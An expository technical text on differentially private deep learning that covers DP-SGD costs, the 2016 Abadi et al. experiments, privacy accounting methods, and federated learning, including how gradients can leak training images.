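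Storing a separate gradient for each example takes memory in proportion to the batch size times the number of parameters (*Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, 2026). In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters. At four bytes per number, one gradient of this network takes about 350 megabytes, so the gradients of 100 images would nearly fill a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. On such a processor, the largest batch that fitted fell from 268 images to 35 when they switched to private training with Opacus, a widely used library. The algorithm can still use larger batches, because the coordinator can process a batch in small portions, add up the clipped gradients, and add the noise once at the end. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues used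 batches of about 25,000 images in this way.

Private training with Opacus was also 2.6 to 3.2 times slower for vision transformers and 4 to 8 times slower for residual networks. Most of the extra time went into the backward pass, which computes the gradients and took 681 milliseconds instead of 164. Clipping and adding up the gradients took only 27 milliseconds. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a much larger slowdown, 10 to 30 times per pass over the data, so the slowdown evidently depends heavily on the implementation.

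Ghost clipping avoids storing a separate gradient for each example. To clip a gradient, the coordinator needs only its Euclidean length, which it can compute for a simple fully connected layer without building the gradient itself. The gradient of one example is a table in which each entry is the product of one input to the layer and one error signal at its output. The Euclidean length of the table equals that of the list of inputs times that of the list of error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the coordinator can therefore compute it from 2,000 numbers instead of a million. It then multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/‖g(x)‖) and runs a second backward pass over the whole batch, which returns the sum of the clipped gradients. Using this method, Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues could fit 257 images in memory, almost as many as without privacy. They found that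 efficient clipping methods of this kind can roughly halve the time that privacy adds.

### The experiments of 2016

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on two public image benchmarks. The privacy unit was one image with its label, and δ was 10⁻⁵ throughout.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits and 10,000 test images. Abadi and colleagues first compressed each image from 784 pixels to 60 numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. This step also uses the training data, so they added noise to make it differentially private. They fed the compressed images into a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. At each training step, they sampled each image with probability 0.01, for an average batch of 600. They clipped the gradient of each layer separately at C = 4. They compared noise multipliers of 2, 4 and 8; a higher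 multiplier allows more steps for the same ε.

At σ = 4, the noise added to the first layer's averaged gradient was larger than the gradient itself. The layer has 60,000 weights, so the noise had a length of about 4 · 4 · √60,000 / 600 ≈ 6.5, while the averaged gradient had a length of at most 4. The network could still learn because the noise is independent at each step and partly cancels out over thousands of steps, whereas the gradients tend to keep pointing in similar directions.

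CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour pictures of things such as ships and cats. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. To avoid computing a separate gradient for each image in the convolutional layers, Abadi and colleagues trained those layers on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different images and classes, which they treated as public. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained only the fully connected layers privately, with C = 3, σ = 6 and batches of 2,000 or 4,000.

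The last column of the table gives the highest confidence that an attacker with a 50% prior can reach about one image, ignoring δ.

| Dataset | ε | Test accuracy | Accuracy without privacy | Limit on the attacker's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 98.3% | 62% |
| MNIST | 2 | 95% | 98.3% | 88% |
| MNIST | 8 | 97% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 67% | about 80% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 70% | about 80% | 98% |
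| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 73% | about 80% | 99.97% |

These results were a large advance in 2016 because the ε for the whole network was in single digits, compared with thousands for Shokri and Shmatikov's system on MNIST. Privacy still reduced accuracy considerably. On MNIST at ε = 2, the private network made about three times as many errors as the ordinary one. The loss was small at ε = 8, but that value gives little formal protection.

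Comparison with the 80% baseline makes the CIFAR-10 results look better than they should, because that baseline also used the fixed convolutional layers. The same network reached about 86% when Abadi and colleagues trained all of it on CIFAR-10 without privacy, and the best networks of the time reached about 96.5%. The privacy guarantee does not cover the CIFAR-100 images, so a company using this approach for chest X-rays would need a public collection similar enough to be useful. Later methods have improved on these accuracies.

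The δ of 10⁻⁵ was also fairly loose. Ponomareva and colleagues advise setting δ far below 1/n, but 1/n is only 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for 60,000 records and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 50,000.

Abadi and colleagues also varied the MNIST settings one at a time at ε = 2. Accuracy depended much more on the batch size and the noise than on the structure of the network. A wider hidden layer did not lower accuracy, although they had expected that it might, because it adds parameters and therefore noise. They suggested that larger networks may tolerate noise better. Leaving out the principal component analysis lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The private networks also had nearly the same accuracy on training and test images, whereas the gap for the ordinary network grew during training. One would expect this if no single image can have much influence.

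Trying many hyperparameter settings on sensitive records also leaks information about them. Abadi and colleagues tried no more than a hundred, and described a selection procedure with which a coordinator could try 6,700 with a privacy loss of ε = 4 for the records in the validation set. Their analysis assumes that each example joins a batch independently, but they say that for efficiency one shuffles the data and divides it into batches of equal size. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues warn that implementations which do this may provide significantly weaker privacy than claimed.

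### The adversary and the trusted coordinator

Abadi and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the full training procedure, including C, σ and q, and has the parameters of the finished network. The adversary may also control some or all of the other training records, which can happen when the data come from the public. For instance, someone could submit strange images to make the network react strongly to Anna's. The guarantee still holds, because the coordinator clips her gradient to length C however long those images have made it.

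Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversary Instantiation* that the proof also holds against an adversary who sees every intermediate model as well as the final one, directly controls the gradients that other participants contribute, and freely chooses the dataset. In most deployments an attacker sees only the final model. The proof includes the intermediate models because researchers know how to analyse a deep network only step by step, by adding up the privacy loss of each noisy update. Nasr and colleagues point out that a direct and much stronger analysis of the final model exists for convex losses. A realistic attacker on a deep network may therefore learn less than ε allows.

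The coordinator's view is far larger, as the worked example shows.

| Item in the worked step | Coordinator | Adversary covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The other two X-rays and their gradients | Sees them | May know or choose them |
| Anna's X-ray and its gradient (3, 4) | Sees both | May have a copy of the X-ray, but does not know whether it was used |
| The sum before noise, (0.9, 0.2) | Sees it | Does not see it |
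| The noise, (−0.7, 1.1) | Draws it | Does not see it |
| The noisy average, (0.07, 0.43), and the updated model | Sees both | May see both |

The coordinator has to keep the hidden items secret, including the noise. An adversary who obtained the noise could subtract it from the noisy sum and get (0.9, 0.2). If the adversary also knew the other two X-rays, subtracting their clipped gradients would leave Anna's, (0.6, 0.8). Someone who stole a log file of the sums before noise could recover her gradient the same way. Everyone whose data is in the training set therefore relies on the coordinator to clip every gradient, draw new noise of the right size at each step, and delete or lock away everything that existed before the noise was added.

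Abadi and colleagues state this limit openly: they assume centrally held data and worry only about what the model reveals.

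## Adding up the privacy loss over many steps (2016 to 2021)

The accountant combines the privacy losses of the individual training steps into one ε and one δ for the whole run. It doesn't affect the training, so a better accountant lets us prove a smaller ε for the same network. The coordinator can then add less noise or train for longer. According to Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, reducing ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many passes over the data within the same privacy budget.

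### Why simple addition fails

Abadi and colleagues compare accounting methods on a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. Each record enters about 100 batches. Under simple composition, each step must have a δ of 10⁻⁹ for the total to be 10⁻⁵. One use of the Gaussian mechanism then has ε ≈ 1.4, so the total ε is about 14,000.

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan improved on this in 2010 with the advanced composition theorem, also known as strong composition. If each of k steps satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then for any δ′ > 0 the whole sequence satisfies it with

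ε_total = ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1) and δ_total = kδ + δ′.

When ε is small, the first term dominates and the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. For ten thousand steps at ε = 0.01, with δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the total is about 5.8, compared with 100 under simple addition.

The theorem is still loose for DP-SGD because it uses only one ε and one δ per step and ignores the shape of the noise. The 1.4 above describes a very unlucky draw of the noise, and adding it up 10,000 times assumes that every draw is that unlucky.

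### The privacy loss as a random variable

A better method keeps track of how much each output is likely to reveal. Let D contain Anna's record and D′ lack it. The privacy loss at an output o is

c(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ),

with probability densities in place of probabilities for continuous outputs. A positive loss means that the output is evidence for her presence, and a negative loss is evidence against it. At zero, as Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, put it, both datasets explain the output equally well. The output depends on random noise, so the loss is a random variable too.

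Abadi and colleagues reduce the analysis of a training step, whose output may have millions of coordinates, to a single coordinate. Anna's clipped gradient points in one direction, and in every other direction the noisy sum has the same distribution with or without her. Let z be the component of the noisy sum along her direction, minus the other examples' contribution and divided by C. Without her, z follows N(0, σ²), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². If her record is in the batch and her gradient has the full length C, z follows N(1, σ²). The privacy loss is then (2z − 1)/(2σ²). For σ = 4, it has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so a loss of 1.4 is more than five standard deviations above the mean.

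Even though each step starts from the model that the earlier steps produced, their privacy losses add up, because the probability of a whole sequence of outputs is a product of conditional probabilities and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If Anna's record were in every batch, the total loss over 10,000 steps would have a mean of 312.5 and a standard deviation of 25. This is far less than 14,000 but still useless as a guarantee. A meaningful total also has to reflect that most batches do not contain her record.

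### Amplification by sampling

Bassily and colleagues had already relied on this effect, known as amplification by sampling. If Anna's record is in the dataset, it enters a batch with probability q, so z follows the mixture

(1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²),

and otherwise it follows N(0, σ²). With q = 0.01, these two distributions are almost the same. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, write the privacy loss at z as

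ln(1 − q + q · e^((2z − 1)/(2σ²))).

At z = 4, the privacy loss is 0.0024. If her record were certain to be in the batch, the loss at the same point would be 0.22, about 90 times as much.

The effect on ε follows from the definition of differential privacy. Let P₀ be the probability of some set of outputs when Anna's record is not in the batch, and P₁ the probability when it is. The noise guarantees that P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₀ + δ. If her record is sampled with probability q, these outputs have probability (1 − q)P₀ + qP₁, which is at most (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P₀ + qδ. A step with ε = 1.18 and δ = 10⁻⁷ becomes a step with ε ≈ 0.022 and δ = 10⁻⁹. Simply adding ε over 10,000 such steps gives about 220.

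This gain depends on the attacker not knowing which examples the coordinator drew. An attacker who knows that Anna's record was in a particular batch compares N(1, σ²) with N(0, σ²) at that step, as if there had been no sampling. If her record was in 100 known batches, even an exact calculation gives ε ≈ 13 for the run. The coordinator knows who is in each batch when it draws the batches itself, and often in federated learning, where it may see who takes part. The formulas also assume that each record is drawn independently, but many implementations shuffle the records and split them into batches instead.

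### The moments accountant

To add up the losses without assuming the worst at every step, Abadi and colleagues track the log moments of the privacy loss,

α(λ) = ln E[e^(λc)],

for a range of positive values of λ. A large λ gives more weight to rare, large losses. The accountant works as follows:

1. For each λ, compute α(λ) for one step from the mixture and N(0, σ²). Do this for both directions, adding a record and removing one, and keep the larger value.
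2. Add the values for all the steps. The noise is independent from step to step, so the expectation of the product of the e^(λc) terms is the product of their expectations, and the logarithms add.
3. For the chosen δ, compute ε = (α_total(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ for each λ, and report the smallest.

Step 3 uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average. It implies that the total loss reaches ε with probability at most e^(α_total(λ) − λε), which step 3 sets equal to δ. Outputs with a smaller loss satisfy the e^ε limit, and the others together have probability at most δ, so the run is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

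For a small sampling rate, Abadi and colleagues prove that the log moments over T steps are at most about

α(λ) ≈ T q² λ(λ + 1) / ((1 − q)σ²).

The proof requires σ ≥ 1, q < 1/(16σ) and λ ≤ σ² ln(1/(qσ)). In the example, q must be below 0.0156 and λ can be at most 51. Sampling 1% of the data cuts the log moments by a factor of about 10,000, because they scale with q².

Here Tq² = 1, so the total is λ(λ + 1)/15.84. At λ = 14 this is 13.3, and ln(1/δ) is 11.5. Their sum divided by 14 is about 1.8, close to the minimum over λ. A smaller λ increases ln(1/δ)/λ, and a larger λ increases the other term, (λ + 1)/15.84.

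When Abadi and colleagues computed the moments by numerical integration instead, they obtained 1.26. Most of the difference arises because the proof of the formula replaces e^(1/σ²) − 1 with an upper bound, 2/σ². For σ = 4, this raises the value from 0.0645 to 0.125. Without that replacement, the leading term also gives about 1.26, near λ = 19.

| Accounting method, δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε after 10,000 steps | ε after 40,000 steps |
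|---|---|---|
| Simple addition, ignoring the sampling | about 14,000 | about 58,000 |
| Simple addition with amplification by sampling | about 220 | about 980 |
| Strong composition with amplification by sampling | 9.34 | 24.22 |
| Moments accountant, formula above | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Moments accountant, numerical integration | 1.26 | 2.55 |

An attacker who starts out 50% sure that Anna's record was in the data could become as much as 99.99% sure at ε = 9.34, but at most 78% sure at ε = 1.26. The network and the noise are the same in both cases.

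### Rényi and zero-concentrated differential privacy

Abadi and colleagues used the moments as an internal tool and reported the result as a single ε and δ. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, turned them into a privacy definition. The Rényi divergence of order a > 1 between two distributions P and Q is

D_a(P‖Q) = (1/(a − 1)) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^a], with x drawn from Q.

A procedure M satisfies Rényi differential privacy of order a at level r if the Rényi divergence D_a(M(D)‖M(D′)) is at most r for all neighbouring datasets D and D′. With a = λ + 1, the divergence equals α(λ)/λ, where α(λ) is the quantity used by the moments accountant.

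The definition makes it easier to combine different procedures. Suppose the company trains a network on the pooled records and also publishes noisy counts from them. It can add the two Rényi levels at each order and convert to ε and δ once at the end. A Gaussian mechanism satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and choosing one pair for each procedure before combining them discards information. Rényi differential privacy also rules out the procedure that publishes a patient's full record with probability δ, because that output is impossible when the record is absent and the divergence is therefore infinite.

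The final conversion still loses something. Mironov's formula, ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(a − 1), is the same as step 3 of the moments accountant. Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LAP2*, use a tighter one from Balle and colleagues:

ε = α(λ)/λ + ln(λ/(λ + 1)) − (ln δ + ln(λ + 1))/λ.

With the same moments as before, this lowers the example's ε from 1.26 to about 1.04. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes the conversion as inherently lossy and takes the best of four published formulas. Some of the loss is avoidable. The usual definition leaves out orders below 1, which weakens the result even for the Gaussian mechanism, according to *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026). *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) proves conversion laws in a proof assistant, so that a computer can check them.

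For a Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ, the divergence of order a is a/(2σ²), a straight line through the origin. Bun and Steinke built their definition around such lines. A procedure satisfies ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy (ρ-zCDP) if, for all neighbours and every order a > 1,

D_a(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρa.

The Gaussian mechanism has ρ = 1/(2σ²), and the ρs of successive steps add up. The conversion to ε and δ is

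ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For the attacker who knows which 100 batches contained Anna's record, ρ = 100/32 ≈ 3.1, which gives ε ≈ 15, fairly close to the exact value of about 13. For a group of k records, ρ grows to k²ρ, so a per-image guarantee of ρ weakens to 9ρ for Anna's three X-rays together.

This single number does not work well with sampling. For whole numbers λ, the log moment of one sampled step is

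α(λ) = ln Σ C(λ+1, j) · (1 − q)^(λ+1−j) · q^j · e^((j² − j)/(2σ²)), summed over j from 0 to λ + 1,

where C(λ+1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from λ + 1. At low orders the first few terms dominate, and sampling helps a great deal. At high orders the last term takes over, because its exponential outgrows any power of q. In the example, this happens around λ = 150. A valid ρ has to cover every order, so it must be as large as if there were no sampling, and 10,000 steps would come to ε ≈ 430. Rényi accountants avoid the problem because they can pick a low order. zCDP is better suited to training methods that do not rely on random sampling.

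### Gaussian differential privacy

Rényi divergences are convenient to add but hard to interpret. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, start instead from the attacker's hypothesis test of whether Anna's record is in the data. They plot the lowest false-negative rate that any attack could achieve at each false-positive rate. This curve completely describes a procedure's privacy, whereas a single pair of ε and δ only bounds the curve.

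A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if this decision is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) after a single draw. At a false-positive rate t, the attacker's false-negative rate is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − t) − μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. A procedure with μ = 3 is hardly private, since an attacker can keep both error rates down to 0.07.

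One use of the Gaussian mechanism has μ = 1/σ, and T uses without sampling have μ = √T/σ. The conversion to ε and δ is exact:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Dong and colleagues also proved a central limit theorem for privacy. When many steps each reveal a little, the sequence behaves almost like a single Gaussian mechanism. For sampled DP-SGD, this gives the approximation μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), which is 0.25 in the example. An attacker with a 50% prior who saw every noisy step would guess correctly at most about 55% of the time. An attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000 could correctly flag about 2.3 members in 1,000. These figures describe an attack's average success more directly than the 78% ceiling, which applies to the most revealing outputs.

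For δ = 10⁻⁵, a μ of 0.25 corresponds to ε ≈ 0.94, but this is an approximation, not an upper limit. Gopi and colleagues show that the approximation significantly understates ε for a run with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. With so little noise, a step that does use the record can reveal a lot, and a normal distribution gives too little weight to such rare, large losses. A coordinator relying on the approximation would therefore promise more privacy than it delivers. The Rényi accountant overstates ε on the same run, so its guarantee holds, but the model loses accuracy to unnecessary noise.

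### Computing the whole distribution

Koskela and colleagues avoided both kinds of error by computing the distribution of the total privacy loss numerically. The total is a sum of independent losses, so its distribution is the convolution of the single-step distributions. Their Fourier accountant puts the loss distribution of one step on a grid of n points and applies the fast Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication. It then raises each transformed value to the power T and transforms the result back. The transforms take on the order of n log n operations. They also derived the loss distributions for batches of a fixed size, drawn with or without replacement.

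From the final distribution, the accountant computes

δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − c))].

An output with loss c above ε breaks the e^ε limit, but only a fraction 1 − e^(ε − c) of its probability exceeds the limit. The moments accountant counts the whole probability of such outputs towards δ, and uses Markov's inequality to bound that probability. Most of its looseness comes from this.

The grid introduces rounding errors that build up over the steps. Gopi and colleagues made these errors mostly cancel by shifting the grid so that the rounded loss has the same mean as the true one. The error then grows with √T instead of T, so a run of 10,000 steps can use a grid about 100 times as coarse. In their comparison, an implementation of the earlier Fourier method became unstable beyond 2,000 steps. Their program returns very close upper and lower bounds on ε, so a coordinator can see how much a better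 accountant could still lower it. The program accepts only δ above 10⁻¹⁰ because ordinary computer arithmetic limits its accuracy at very small probabilities.

Adding up the privacy loss has been close to a solved problem for independently sampled batches since 2021. Recent work extends numerical accounting to other ways of choosing batches. In *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, Feldman and Shenfeld (2026) study a scheme that uses each person's data in a fixed number of steps, chosen at random from the whole run. This scheme is known to improve on independent sampling in private optimisation. Their accounting algorithm is several orders of magnitude faster than the previous one at high accuracy.

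### Releasing only the final model

All these accountants assume an attacker who sees every noisy step, whereas a clinic usually sees only the final model. For convex losses, the total for all the steps can greatly overstate what the final model reveals. Consider a model with one parameter x, the loss x²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies x by 0.9 and adds noise with standard deviation s. If Anna's record is used only in the first step, its effect shrinks to less than 0.003% of its original size after 100 more steps, while every step adds fresh noise. If her record instead shifts x by d at every step, the total shift never exceeds 10d, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the standard deviation of the accumulated noise approaches 2.3s. In Gaussian differential privacy, μ is then at most 4.4 · d/s for an attacker who sees only the final x, however long training lasts. For an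 attacker who sees all T steps, μ is √T · d/s, which reaches 100 · d/s after 10,000 steps.

Feldman and colleagues introduced this kind of argument in 2018 as privacy amplification by iteration. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) reviews what followed. The first result covered smooth convex losses with bounded gradients and a random stopping time. In 2021, Chourasia and colleagues showed that the Rényi privacy loss levels off exponentially fast for smooth, strongly convex losses, and Ye and Shokri extended this to minibatches in 2022. Altschuler and colleagues (2024) proved that the privacy loss stops growing even without strong convexity, as long as the loss function is smooth and convex with bounded gradients and training keeps the parameters inside a bounded region. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* extended the argument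 to the hypothesis-testing framework of Dong and colleagues, with an exact result for strongly convex losses.

Watkins and Arora revisit the objective perturbation of Chaudhuri and colleagues, in which the coordinator draws noise once, before training. The original privacy proof covered only the model that exactly minimises the training objective, which real training never quite reaches. Watkins and Arora show that, for a class of regularised linear models that includes logistic regression, the model after finitely many steps of gradient descent is also private. The extra privacy loss from stopping early shrinks geometrically with the number of steps.

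Most of these theorems do not apply to deep networks, whose losses are non-convex. On a smooth convex loss, a gradient step with a suitable learning rate never moves two parameter settings further apart, so later noise gradually hides the difference made by an early record. A step on a non-convex loss can move them further apart, so the early record's effect may not fade.

The most general result that Watkins and Arora describe, by Chien and Li (2025), requires only a bounded parameter region and a Hölder-continuous gradient, meaning one that cannot jump between nearby parameter settings. In principle, this could cover some non-convex networks. But many networks, including those of Abadi and colleagues, use rectified linear units, whose gradient jumps at zero, and ordinary DP-SGD does not confine the parameters to a bounded region. Even where the conditions hold, a bound that levels off is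 useful only if it does so below the total from ordinary composition. For most deep networks, coordinators therefore still report the ε for an attacker who sees every step.

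## Federated learning and what updates reveal to the coordinator (2017 to 2022)

Unlike standard DP-SGD, federated learning leaves the records with their owners. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for mobile phones, because the photos people take and the text they type (including passwords) are useful for training but risky to store in one place. The participating devices or organisations, such as the five hospitals, are called clients.

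### Federated averaging

Shokri and Shmatikov had already let participants train locally and upload changes to a shared model. For phones, the bottleneck is communication, since a typical phone uploads slowly and joins only when it is charging and on free wi-fi. McMahan and colleagues therefore had each client do more training between uploads. Each round of their algorithm, federated averaging, works as follows:

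1. The coordinator picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters θ.
2. Each chosen client k splits its nₖ examples into batches and trains on them by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, starting from θ, for a fixed number of passes.
3. The client sends its new parameters θₖ back to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more examples: θ ← Σ (nₖ/n) · θₖ, where n is the total number of examples on the chosen clients.

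A hospital with 20,000 X-rays and batches of 50 takes 400 local steps per pass through its data. A client can instead take a single step on all its data at once, which amounts to sending the coordinator one average gradient. Federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than this single-step version.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can give a useless network. This happened when they averaged two networks trained to classify digits from different random starting parameters. When both started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. This is why every client begins each round from the same θ.

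### What the coordinator receives

McMahan and colleagues argued that federated learning has clear privacy advantages over storing the data centrally. An update contains only what is needed to improve a particular model, and the coordinator can delete it after use. The update can never contain more information than the data it was computed from, and will generally contain much less.

An update cannot contain more information than the data it was computed from, but this is a weak guarantee, since an exact copy of the data would also satisfy it. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that the privacy benefit depends on the content of the update. If a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero gradients can reveal exactly which words someone typed. The researchers expected the summed gradients of an image network to be harder to attack, "though attacks are still possible",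 and wrote that clients must still place some trust in the coordinator.

An honest-but-curious coordinator that runs federated averaging without further protection has:

- the network's architecture, the loss and the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of local passes;
- the exact parameters θ from which each client starts;
- the parameters θₖ that each client returns, and therefore its update, θₖ − θ;
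- the number of examples behind each update;
- the identity of the client, unless the clients send their updates through an anonymous channel;
- the running averages kept by normalisation layers, if the clients share them;
- the finished model.

The coordinator does not receive a client's records, their labels, or the intermediate models from its local training. If the client takes only one step, its update is −η times a gradient, where η is the learning rate. The coordinator knows η, so it can compute the gradient from the update.

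### An exact leak from a linear layer

In one simple case, the coordinator can read the training example directly from the gradient. Consider a fully connected layer y = Wx + b, where x is the layer's input, W a table of weights and b a list of biases. Let h be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output y. Each output is yᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, summed over j, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = hᵢxⱼ and ∂L/∂bᵢ = hᵢ.

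The gradient for W is hxᵀ and the gradient for b is h. Row i of the gradient for W is the input x multiplied by hᵢ, and the client also sends hᵢ as the gradient for bᵢ. Dividing the row by hᵢ gives x exactly, as long as hᵢ is not zero.

Suppose an image has three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and the layer has two outputs, with h = (0.5, −2).

| Output | Row of the gradient for W | Entry of the gradient for b | Row divided by entry |
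|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.45, 0.25) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) |
| 2 | (−0.4, −1.8, −1) | −2 | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) |

The coordinator can do this calculation without the label, the weights, the rest of the network or the learning rate, which cancels in the division. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) credits Phong and colleagues (2017) as among the first to discuss the leak. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that the coordinator can recover the input to a fully connected layer this way wherever the layer sits in the network. If the layer comes first, its input is the image. But most image networks begin with convolutional layers and end with a fully connected one, so the calculation gives the coordinator only the processed features that reach the last layer.

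When a batch has more than one example, the examples' gradients add up. Suppose a second image, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), contributes 0.3 to the first bias gradient. The first row becomes (0.28, 0.48, 0.34) and the bias entry becomes 0.8. Dividing the row by the bias entry now gives (0.35, 0.6, 0.425), a weighted average of the two images.

This averaging does not hide every image. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative. When a unit outputs zero for an image, that image adds nothing to the unit's row of the gradient. If a unit responds to only one image in the batch, its row contains that image alone, and the division is exact again. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens by chance in a first layer with 1,000 units and random weights. From the gradient of a batch of 100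 images, they perfectly recovered about 5% of the images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and over 20% of those from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of photographs. On MNIST, the share rose to 17% after the network had trained for 30 passes over the data.

Boenisch and colleagues also point out that the division can still work after many local steps, because each step changes the row by another multiple of x. But it gives an exact copy only if the unit responds to the same single example throughout the round, which is plausible for a phone with a few dozen photos but much less so for a hospital with 20,000 X-rays.

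### Reconstruction by matching gradients

For networks that begin with convolutional layers, an attacker can search for an image that would have produced the observed gradient. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, proposed the following attack for a client that sends a gradient G:

1. Fill a dummy image x′ and a dummy label y′ with random numbers.
2. Compute the gradient that the network with parameters θ would produce on them.
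3. Measure its squared distance from G.
4. Change x′ and y′ slightly to reduce the distance, and repeat from step 2.

The attack thus looks for the x′ and y′ that minimise

‖∇L(θ, x′, y′) − G‖².

This is the reverse of training, since the parameters stay fixed and the data change. Zhu and colleagues obtained nearly identical copies of small images from four datasets, including MNIST digits and photographs of faces, with a mean squared error below 0.03 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They also attacked the language model BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. After 30 iterations, they had recovered most of the wording of three sentences from a conference website.

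The setting favoured the attacker. The networks had random, untrained weights, and Zhu and colleagues had replaced the ReLUs with smooth functions and removed the strides, which shrink an image as it passes through the network. Even so, the attack worked only for batches of up to eight images and resolutions of up to 64 × 64 pixels.

Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on more ordinary networks. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the network already fits an example, while its direction carries information about the image. Their objective therefore compares only directions:

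1 − ⟨∇L(θ, x′, y), G⟩ / (‖∇L(θ, x′, y)‖ · ‖G‖) + α · TV(x′).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The total variation, TV(x′), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Including it favours smooth images over noise, and α sets how strongly. Geiping and colleagues treat the label y as known because an attacker can usually work it out for a single image. In a classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, the bias gradient in the last layer is negative only for the correct class.

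They compared the two objectives on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 20 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 per pixel, and 10 decibels to 0.32.

| Network | Squared distance | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small smooth network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| Residual network, untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| Residual network, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

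The original attack works nearly perfectly on the kind of network Zhu and colleagues designed it for, but fails on a trained residual network. The newer attack gives recognisable images in all four cases. Geiping and colleagues also reconstructed single ImageNet photographs from a trained network with 152 layers, so depth alone does not prevent the attack. The results varied greatly between images. Two photographs of fish came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan revealed almost nothing.

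### What weakens the attack

Large batches make reconstruction harder because there are more unknowns to find from the same number of equations. The gradient of a network with a million parameters gives a million equations. A greyscale X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 unknowns, so a batch of 20 has more than a million. This count is only a rough guide, since the equations are non-linear and some images affect the gradient far more than others. When Geiping and colleagues attacked the average gradient of 100 small images, most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed the object clearly, so averaging over a large batch of X-rays could still leave some patients exposed.

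Taking many local steps may give a client little protection if it keeps using the same images. The coordinator can simulate the client's local training on dummy images and compare the resulting update with the real one. Geiping and colleagues found that 100 local steps on one image did not protect it. With eight images in a single batch, five passes gave reconstructions of about the same quality as one pass (16.6 and 16.5 decibels). Splitting the eight images into batches of two lowered the quality to 14.7 decibels. These experiments used an untrained network and at most eight images per client. Reconstructing images from a hospital that takes 400 steps on 20,000 different images would be much harder, and these results don't come close to showing that it can be done.

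Unknown labels also make it harder to reconstruct images from gradients. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, note that the methods for inferring labels fail when several images in a batch share a label, because the attacker can't tell how many images have that label or which ones they are. In a pneumonia classifier with two classes, this happens in every batch of three or more images.

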